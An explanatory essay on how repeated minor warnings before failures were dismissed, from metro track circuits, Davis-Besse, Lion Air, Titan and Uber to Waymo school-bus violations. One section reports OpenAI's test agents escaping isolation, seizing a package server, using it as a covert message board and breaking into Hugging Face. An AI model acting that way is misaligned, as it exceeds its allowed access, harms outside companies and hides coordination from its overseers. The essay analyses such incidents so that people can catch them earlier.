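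The metro also had a better tool than a tally, because the same fault had nearly caused two collisions in 2005. Circuit C2-111, in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn, failed to detect a stopped train, and the operator of the train behind saw it and braked about 50 feet short. Soon afterwards the circuit failed to detect his train too, and the next operator stopped about 20 feet short. A signal engineer found out only because he overheard someone mention emergency braking while working on a different problem.

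The metro's engineers responded with a program that searched the recorded data for blocks that read vacant too soon after a train entered the next block. Even a short train needs at least three seconds to leave a block after its front enters the next one, so an earlier vacant reading meant that the system had stopped detecting a train that was still there. The engineers also issued a bulletin telling technicians to place a test shunt in the middle of each block. After Fort Totten, investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor. All six had been working for the metro in 2005, but none knew of that requirement. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the metro's general manager, lists the failure to adopt the shunt test across the system as part of the probable cause, along with the faulty circuit equipment.

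The engineers ran their program weekly for about a year and then handed it to the maintenance department, recommending a monthly run on three hours of peak traffic. Some managers said the monthly runs were happening, but a superintendent who looked for records found none. Even the recommended schedule would probably have missed the fault, because a monthly run had about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days when B2-304 was failing to detect trains. A weekly run would have had roughly a three-in-four chance. After the accident, engineers began running an improved version twice a day.

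By 17 June, one crew knew that the circuit was bobbing after a repair, and another soon learned that it had passed a test. Train operators saw their speed commands drop out at the same spot, and engineers elsewhere knew that a circuit could pass the test at its end but fail in its middle. The computer archive had recorded nearly every missed train. The NTSB recommended that the safety, operations, maintenance and engineering departments regularly review the recorded data together, as many airlines do with flight-recorder data.

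### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. They found a cavity next to it, 20 to 30 square inches in area, that went all the way through 6.63 inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about 0.3 inches thick on average, was holding in the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do.

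The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks, it flashes into steam and leaves the acid behind. Engineers expected dry boric acid on the hot lid to do little harm, but wet acid can corrode ordinary steel quickly, at around four inches a year in some tests. The leak at Davis-Besse came through a crack in one of the nozzles that hold the control rods. The *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) from the plant's operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), estimates that the crack broke through the nozzle wall between 1994 and 1996.

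Signs of the leak appeared in several parts of the plant. The table below combines FENOC's account with two from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): *Possible Indicators of Ongoing Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2002), a notice to other plants, and the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. "Unidentified leakage" is cooling water that operators know the plant is losing, but don't know from where.

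| Date | Signal | What the plant made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured boric acid on part of the lid | Old leakage from flanges above the lid |
| 1998 (refuelling) | More red and brown deposits, but only one minor flange leak | Old flange leakage again |
| Late 1998 | Unidentified leakage rises about tenfold | A piping change that released relief-valve leakage into the building |
| November 1998 | Boric acid coats the building's air coolers | The same piping change |
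| March 1999 | Boric acid clogs the filters of the radiation monitors | The same piping change |
| May 1999 | After workers reverse the change, leakage stays at about twice its normal level | Leaking flanges |
| July 1999 | Deposits washed off a cooler are rust-coloured | Surface corrosion of the cooler and ageing of the deposits |
| November 1999 | A laboratory has found iron oxide in the filters | No source established |
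| April 2000 | Large red-brown deposits flow out from under the lid's insulation | Workers repair five flanges and clean off part of the deposits |
| June 2000 to May 2001 | The coolers foul repeatedly | Possibly flange leaks that the repairs had not cured |

Different people treated these signs as separate chores. One engineer tracked the air pressure in the coolers and arranged for a team to wash them when it fell too low. The teams did this 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The engineer told the task force that he opened the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as one was finished. Technicians even scheduled other jobs inside the reactor building to coincide with the cleaning, an example of the normalization of deviance. The radiation protection staff led the removal of deposits from the lid and treated it as routine decontamination, for which nobody wrote detailed instructions.

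The monitors behind the clogged filters sampled the building's air to detect leaks from the reactor. Between 1998 and 2002 they became inoperable hundreds of times. Staff moved the sampling points to places where the filters clogged less often, and installed large air filters in the building to catch the boric acid and iron oxide. The company also got the regulator's permission to relax a rule that could force a shutdown within hours when both sets of monitors were out of service. The NRC task force found three internal reports about the monitors, none of which considered whether the monitors were detecting a real leak from the reactor's pressure boundary.

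The first explanation, the piping change, was reasonable. In October 1998 engineers had altered the pipes downstream of some relief valves because they feared the pipes might overstress the valves' nozzles. Any leakage past the valves then went straight into the building's air, which accounted for the higher leakage, the coated coolers and the clogged filters. Because one known source could explain all three, together they were not much stronger evidence of a second leak than any one alone, as with the repeated alerts from the pump's loose cable. But the task force noted that the steam from those valves carried much less boron than ordinary reactor water and would have fouled the coolers less than the staff assumed.

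The explanation became much weaker in May 1999, when workers restored the pipes. Unidentified leakage fell from about 0.8 gallons per minute to about 0.2, but it had been below 0.1 before the pipes were altered. The coolers needed cleaning twice more that summer. The plant now blamed the flanges that join the control-rod mechanisms to their nozzles. These had leaked for years. FENOC reports that total unidentified leakage reached 0.4 gallons per minute in the early 1990s, when many of them were leaking at once, but those leaks had not fouled the coolers. Inspections found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only a minor leak in 1998, while the deposits on the lid grew. The iron oxide also had to come from corroding metal somewhere.

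Anyone who had compared all these records would have found that each local explanation conflicted with something in another file. The regulator could have done this too. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable, citing as one reason that the NRC had not integrated the information it held about the plant.

A fixed threshold also contributed. Unidentified leakage never reached the threshold of 1 gallon per minute, and neither the plant's operating rules nor the regulator's guidance covered a marked rise below that level. When leakage passed the plant's own limit of 0.75 gallons per minute in April 1999, staff repaired the relief-valve leakage but did not search thoroughly for other leaks. A nozzle leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly could still cause rapid corrosion. The task force recommended that inspectors respond to adverse trends in leakage as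 well as to its level.

The NRC was more cautious about what the signs could prove. According to its notice, they "do not provide clear evidence of the degradation", though they might give a plant's staff an opportunity to suspect it. The NRC also noted that other events at Davis-Besse, such as the flange leaks, sometimes made the signs harder to interpret. FENOC similarly concluded that fouling of the coolers could not by itself be tied to a leaking nozzle. The radiation monitors could not distinguish a nozzle leak from any other leak, and defects in the reactor's fuel were raising their readings at the same time.

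It is still unclear why the coolers stopped needing cleaning in May 2001, when the leak was presumably still growing. FENOC suggested that the leak might have begun to produce larger particles that settled before they reached the coolers, but warned that this was conjecture and could prove as wrong as the earlier theory about the flanges.

In April 2000, with the reactor shut down for refuelling, an engineer noted heavy leakage and signs of corrosion on the lid and recommended a detailed inspection. The task force found no record of any result. Workers washed the lid for about 282 hours instead of the planned 30, but left deposits near its centre because the lid was due back on the reactor during the next shift. Two years later, workers found the cavity beside a nozzle close to the centre. Larger openings in the structure around the lid would have made it much easier to inspect and clean,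 but the plant had been postponing that modification since 1990. Together, the signs were strong enough to justify finishing the cleaning and inspecting the bare metal, even though they could not show what was under the deposits.

### Lion Air flight 610, 2018

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, and killed all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) published its final report a year later. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX with two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. A new flight-control function called MCAS relied on one of these sensors at a time. If that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down.

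From 26 October, warning flags on the captain's display showed that his speed and altitude data were missing. The problem came back on later flights. Engineers ran the built-in tests, which the systems passed, and released the aircraft to fly. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement, from a repair shop in Florida, read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT could not establish that anyone had tested it properly after installation.

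On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column shook almost continuously, which is the aircraft's stall warning. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the motor it used. After landing, the captain logged that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a light had come on for the system that gives the controls their feel. He did not log the shaking column or the switched-off motor. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the left-hand air-data system, cleaned an electrical connector and ran ground tests, which were satisfactory. The next crew took off with the same sensor and did not know what had happened on the previous flight.

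The engineer's work matched the log, because a blocked line in the pressure system he cleaned can make speed and altitude readings disagree. But the aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to correct speed and altitude, so one bad angle-of-attack sensor could produce every symptom in the log and the two the captain left out. If the engineer had known all the symptoms, he would have had a much better reason to suspect the part that a colleague had fitted the day before. KNKT listed the incomplete log entry among the factors that contributed to the crash.

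Repeated faults are hard to find in logs like these. The entries recorded missing data before the repair and conflicting data after it, so a rule that counts repeats by symptom name would file them separately. In one sense that would be correct, because the investigation found two different faults. The sensor that the Denpasar engineer removed had an intermittent break in its wiring, and its replacement was misaligned.

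After several dismissals at Lion Air, someone did treat the problem as persistent and changed the sensor, but the repair introduced a more dangerous fault. The danger was in assuming that the repair had worked. Anyone who resets a CUSUM total to zero after a repair makes the same assumption.

### Titan, 2023

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its operator, OceanGate, had built the hull largely from carbon fibre, which was unusual for a crewed vessel at that depth. The company fitted the hull with strain gauges, which measure how far a material deforms under load, and with acoustic sensors to pick up the sound of damage. Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, who died in the implosion, had promoted this system as able to warn a pilot in time to surface.

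On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from its eightieth dive, the people aboard heard a loud bang, and the acoustic sensors recorded it. Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. On the dives that followed, the hull's strain readings no longer varied with depth as they had before. Titan was lost on its eighty-eighth dive.

Two official reports came out in 2025. The NTSB concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated by the end of dive 80 and that the hull had suffered further damage from an unknown cause after dive 82. It found that OceanGate had analysed its monitoring data incorrectly and so did not realise that it should have taken Titan out of service after dive 80. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation said the company should have analysed the data and acted on it during the 2022 expedition. It also criticised OceanGate for relying on the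 monitoring system without inspecting the hull properly.

The evidence at the metro and the nuclear plant was scattered among departments, but OceanGate, a small company, held the whole record itself. It needed to compare each dive competently with the ones before it, which an alarm designed to warn a pilot of sudden failure during a dive does not do.

Titan is also weaker evidence than the other cases of how minor alerts accumulate. A loud bang followed by a lasting change in the hull's behaviour is closer to one strong signal than to a series of weak ones, and a careful engineer could have grounded the vessel for that alone. The case better illustrates how a convenient explanation can lead people to dismiss a strong signal, even when the data that could test the explanation are already stored on a computer.

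### Cases chosen because they failed

All these investigations began with a disaster or a hole in a reactor and worked backwards. Perrow's objection applies to them, since nobody investigates a metro whose track circuits bobbed for years without harm. Fort Totten is unusual because the metro's archive provides part of the missing comparison with harmless cases.

Circuit C2-111, which nearly caused the collisions in 2005, had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the surviving data begin. Another circuit near Fort Totten, B1-245, repeatedly failed to detect trains from December 2007 until August 2009, through a series of repairs after which technicians declared it sound. Neither circuit caused a collision. In late 2009 technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found oscillation in both the transmitter and the receiver of 82. The oscillation was strong enough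 in only eight of these for the metro to require a correction.

Even a circuit that failed to detect trains was unlikely to cause a collision on any given day, because a train also had to stop entirely inside the block with another following it. Any single alarm was even less likely to precede a collision, since the metro's software raised 8,000 circuit alarms a week, or more than 400,000 a year. The faults still needed fixing, because a circuit that fails to detect trains is dangerous even if no one has been hurt yet.

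Hindsight creates a separate problem, because an investigator who knows the cause can pick out the relevant entries from a log full of others. At Davis-Besse the coolers had also fouled in 1992. Staff traced that to a leaking joint and repaired it, and the fouling stopped. In 1998 a valve leak left so much boric acid that one engineer compared it to a sand dune. People who had seen both incidents had good reason to expect that the next deposits would also have an ordinary source. The case against the plant is strongest from May 1999 onwards, when staff had enough information to begin to doubt the ordinary explanations.

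On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the side of the cabin. A warning light for the aircraft's automatic pressurization control had come on during three flights in the previous month, on 7 December, 3 January and 4 January, and the airline had stopped using the aircraft on long flights over water in response. The warnings had nothing to do with the blowout, but because the blowout caused a sudden loss of pressure, it is easy in hindsight to connect the two and see a case of dismissed alerts.

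Within days, however, the NTSB's chair said investigators had no indication that the warnings were connected with the loss of the plug. The NTSB's final report, in 2025, traced the accident to four missing bolts. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to open the plug for a repair and had not put them back. The statement of probable cause concerns Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It lists the federal regulator's weak enforcement as a contributing factor and does not include the pressurization warnings.

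A rule that grounded any aircraft after three similar warnings would have kept this aircraft on the ground on 5 January. But the warnings were unrelated to the bolts behind the cabin wall panel, and a mechanic sent to fix the pressurization controller would have had no reason to remove the panel and check them.

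## Incidents with driverless cars and AI agents

The software of a driverless car may have only a few seconds to compare signals, whereas people in the accidents described so far had days or years. The car's sensors detect many objects that turn out not to matter, and its designers have to decide how strong the evidence of a hazard must be before the car brakes hard.

### An Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

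On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat with instructions to take over in an emergency. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did next.

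The software put each object it detected into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual paths of objects in that class and the object's own earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. It treated anything in the class "other" as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
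|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
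| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A few successive positions would have shown the woman moving towards the car's lane, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where a collision could be prevented only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or by increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take control. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the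 delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

The one-second delay worked like the on-delay on the pump's vibration alert, but a car at 43 miles per hour covers about 19 metres in that time. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if braking within the limits would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

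By a rough calculation from Uber's limits, the car needed to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact to stop in time. At that point the software still placed the pedestrian in the next lane. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have warned the operator sooner but would not have made the car brake hard. The discarded positions and the rule against braking hard merely to soften a crash probably mattered more.

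Late braking could still have saved her. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was in control. Volvo ran its own simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

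The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber was relying on the operator to handle any hazard that the software delayed reacting to, so the safety of the delay depended on her attention.

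Uber's earlier incidents would not have revealed any of this. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car. In the remaining two, one car hit a bent post sticking out into its lane, and another hit a parked car when its operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. A manager reading this list might have worried more about needless braking, since cars that brake unexpectedly get hit from behind.

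A count of how often objects changed class, or how often the software entered its one-second delay, would have been more informative than a list of crashes, which omits both events because neither damages a car. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. The case concerns a 2018 prototype and is weak evidence of how driverless cars brake today.

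### Waymo cars and school buses, 2025 and 2026

On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, which legally requires traffic to stop. According to the trade publication EVMagz, Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the car's path and that the car's sensors could not detect the lights or the stop sign.

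The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document concluded that similar incidents had very probably happened before, noting that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Someone happened to film this incident, but the fleet would have met many other school buses with nobody filming.

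The Austin school district in Texas had cameras on its buses to record drivers who pass them illegally. After hearing about Atlanta, the district searched its recordings for Waymo cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the search found 20 violations since the first week of classes in August. The district's assistant police chief said that none of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. A bus driver who sees one car pass may have no reason to connect it with one that another driver saw on another route.

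Waymo was already changing its software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall it later filed covers versions released on or after 20 August and before 5 November. On 5 November, Waymo also wrote to the district to reassure it about the updates. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district's lawyer replied that five of the 19 violations found by then had happened after that letter. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because Waymo did not finish installing the new version until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials pointed to at least three violations after that date.

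The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka emailed the company (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025), citing the district's 19 cases and asking whether it would do so and whether it had a fix. Waymo declined to suspend service. It said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall formally recorded the update that Waymo had finished installing in November and made no further changes to the cars.

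Another violation occurred in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car first stopped correctly for a school bus. Its software then prompted a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

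In this case the car had stopped and sent a query about the bus, and a human assistant gave the wrong answer. An update that enabled the software to recognise school buses perfectly might not have prevented the violation if the software still deferred to the assistant. The district counted this violation with the earlier ones, which Waymo attributed to a software fault that let cars slow or stop and then carry on. The count showed that children were still at risk, but each case had to be investigated separately to find its cause.

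By mid-January the district had confirmed 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. Waymo's chief safety officer responded that the company's cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week across the country, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He said that none of the violations had led to a collision and that human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in the district.

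These figures are too rough to show whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. The thousands of encounters are national, the 24 violations come from one city, and the 10,000 human violations come from a far larger number of cars. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped bus in Austin. Comparing rates would still miss that Waymo's cars shared the same software, so a violation by one was evidence about the rest, whereas a violation by one human driver reveals little about other drivers.

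The counts give some support to Waymo's claim of improvement. CBS News reports at least four violations in the two months after the November update, a period that included the winter holidays. That leaves at most 20 in the three months before the update. These numbers are too small to show how much the update helped.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It has not yet reached a conclusion.

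Most incidents could come after the fix even if the fix worked, because the recalled software was on the road for only about three months. If NHTSA's count covers most of the following year, about nine school months at half the old rate would still produce more incidents than three months at the full rate. However, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a small blog, reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If the violations also stopped in March, those after the fix must have happened within four months of it, which would suggest that the update did little at first. Choosing between these readings requires the date of each incident and the number of buses the cars met.

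### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the dates of several warnings before the intrusion and one after it.

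The first warning came around 26 May, during earlier research work, when an internal team noticed an agent using the package server to exchange messages with other agents. The team also saw unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's account of those weeks does not record what the team concluded, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board in early July.

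On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They may have reasoned that a hacking test would naturally produce activity that looks like hacking. An alert that such a test would set off anyway has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it weak evidence of a problem. But the test did not require the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, to exchange messages, so the message board was much stronger evidence that something was wrong.

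OpenAI's later investigation found that the agents had already gained administrator-level control of the package server on 26 June, the day before the alert. The responders knew about the message board, but that information did not reach the leaders either.

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the server unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the security gaps. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the server software's developer. The responders had diagnosed a compromised server and repaired it, but the leaders overseeing the response did not know that agents had been using the server to communicate, or why that mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

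The messages were the clearest evidence that the agents were cooperating. The software developer Simon Willison compiled a timeline from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), he writes that OpenAI deleted the messages during the clean-up. However, according to OpenAI's report, staff preserved the server's storage. Both accounts could be true if staff kept a copy for investigation and cleared the working server.

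The repair held for about two days. The server's records show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July and a successful one on 8 July. Agents set up a new message board the same day. OpenAI says these agents had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. If they learned to look for such openings during that training, repairing the server could not undo that learning, and the best time to act would have been in May.

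The intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity on its research systems. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but they did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own breach, and that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI needed this information to connect the two incidents.

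### Could OpenAI have responded earlier?

OpenAI says in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, reporting that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Earlier in August, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had defended the investigators in a post quoted by WIRED, writing that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the working theory at the time was "wildly different from what we know now". He added that there was always room for improvement.

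Stuckey's defence is consistent with OpenAI's account of what the leaders knew on 5 and 6 July. But the leaders lacked the information because employees who had it did not pass it on. WIRED found it unclear why those employees had not told executives. The defence also does not apply to the on-call staff of 27 June, whose colleagues had found the message board and linked it to ExploitGym.

The hindsight objection to accident investigations partly applies here too. OpenAI was running very many agents, including tens of thousands in the ExploitGym experiments of early July, so a few were bound to behave oddly. Nobody could have been expected to predict an attack on Hugging Face from the evidence of 5 July.

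The staff could have justified a longer pause without predicting that attack. By 5 July, OpenAI had had two security incidents on the same server in eight days, and its employees knew between them that agents had been exchanging messages and had reached the internet without permission. Anyone with all of this information would have had good reason to doubt that repairing the server was enough. They could have delayed the tests until someone understood why agents kept misusing the server, or watched the agents closely once the tests resumed. Jake Williams, an executive at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked in WIRED why OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests this closely. Losing some research time to a delay would have been much less serious than a break-in at another company.

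OpenAI also says that a monitoring system it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after it knew what the system needed to catch. Even if the estimate is right, a warning one or two days ahead would have come later than the three that staff had already received. Those three needed someone with the authority to act on them, and OpenAI has since announced new rules for escalating such warnings and pausing tests.

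Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the agent transcripts the researchers read date from that week or later. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI investigated or its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

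The researchers therefore provide independent evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but not of how staff handled the warnings in May, June and early July. OpenAI also asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was helping with OpenAI's response at the time.

### Comparing the three cases

Uber's software kept losing track of an object and discarded the evidence within seconds, before anyone had an alert to dismiss. An attentive operator could have looked up and braked, but could not have known about the tracking failure. Only the engineers who designed the software could have prevented that failure, and only before the trip.

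In Austin, the school district could find the pattern because its evidence came from bus cameras rather than from Waymo. If a car's software wrongly classifies passing a bus as allowed, the car's log may show an ordinary manoeuvre. The bus cameras recorded the stop arm and the car regardless of how the software classified the situation. Waymo's remote assistant was a weaker check because the assistant's answer replaced the software's cautious response instead of adding to the evidence.

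Counting would have been harder at OpenAI, where staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, suspicious network activity in June and a server outage in July. A log sorted by type of event would have shown one of each, while sorting by server would have put the message board, the June alert and the outage together. In Austin, grouping by type worked well at first but later combined a software fault with a human mistake. The grouping therefore affects which patterns a reader can find, and staff may not know which grouping is best until they have some idea of the fault.

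The Austin district searched its recordings before any child there had been hurt, whereas the NTSB and OpenAI investigated after a death and a break-in. But the district searched because of a video from Atlanta, and a city without cameras on its buses would have found nothing. To judge the OpenAI on-call staff's advice on 27 June fairly, one would also need to know how many similar alerts from hacking tests had turned out to be harmless.

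## How people respond to repeated minor alerts

After many false alerts, people tend to respond to later ones more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Hospitals and software companies more often use the term "alert fatigue", a looser term that also covers the strain of handling too many alerts, true or false. Raising the share of true alerts should weaken the cry-wolf effect, but operators might still tire if the total number of alerts stayed high.

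A person who receives an alert decides whether to look into it, checks it with varying care, and judges how likely a fault is. The outcome affects how the person treats the next alert. Psychologists have mostly studied these steps in separate experiments.

### Laboratory experiments

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted participants with alarms while they worked on a task. About 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as they expected alarms to be true. For example, someone who expected a quarter of the alarms to be true would answer about a quarter of them. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

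Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe it as an instinctive response that people show even when it lowers their total reward. It works badly when alerts look alike. The detector in the first section produced 2,093 alerts, of which 95 were true. An operator who matched that rate would investigate about 95 alerts chosen at random and find about four faults. The operator would do better to answer either every alert or none, depending on how serious a missed fault is. However, answering a few alerts can show the operator that the machine has aged and that more of its alerts are now true, which answering none cannot.

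In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied how people check alerts. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that the experimenters had made hard to read. In half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each, the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key when they noticed.

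One group of students worked without an aid. Each of the other three had a different automated aid that was supposed to speak a warning whenever the gauge left its range. One aid made no errors. Another caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the last gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. A higher detection score in the table means people were better at telling failures from normal readings.

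| Aid | Detection score | Seconds to respond when the aid gave a true alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (in the corresponding trials) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave many false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts but took about four times as long to respond as students with a perfect aid. They also agreed with about a third of the false alerts. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were double-checking the gauge before they answered. Students whose aid missed most failures still trusted its alerts and responded as fast as those with the perfect aid.

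False alarms also made students trust the aid less when it was silent. In quiet periods they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. A designer who sets a low threshold as a precaution may therefore distract people from their other work even when no alert is sounding.

Each group had only eight students, and the experimenters excluded one from the group with misses. The screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. Few operators of real machinery get such prompt feedback or see a real failure in half of their checks.

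Even an operator who checks every alert may learn too little from a series of them. *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) describes experiments with two bags of poker chips, one containing 700 red and 300 blue chips and the other 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the probability that this is the mainly red bag at 70% to 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Edwards estimated that it took between two and five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should have. He thought people understood what a single chip meant but could not combine the evidence from several.

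If operators discounted alerts as heavily as Edwards's participants discounted poker chips, the ten alerts that should raise the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 51% would raise it only to between 0.4% and 3%. This estimate extrapolates from poker chips to machinery, and people do not always revise their beliefs too little. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, found that people pay too much attention to how striking a piece of evidence is and too little to how much evidence there is. On this account, an operator would overreact to one loud alert and underreact to a long series of faint ones.

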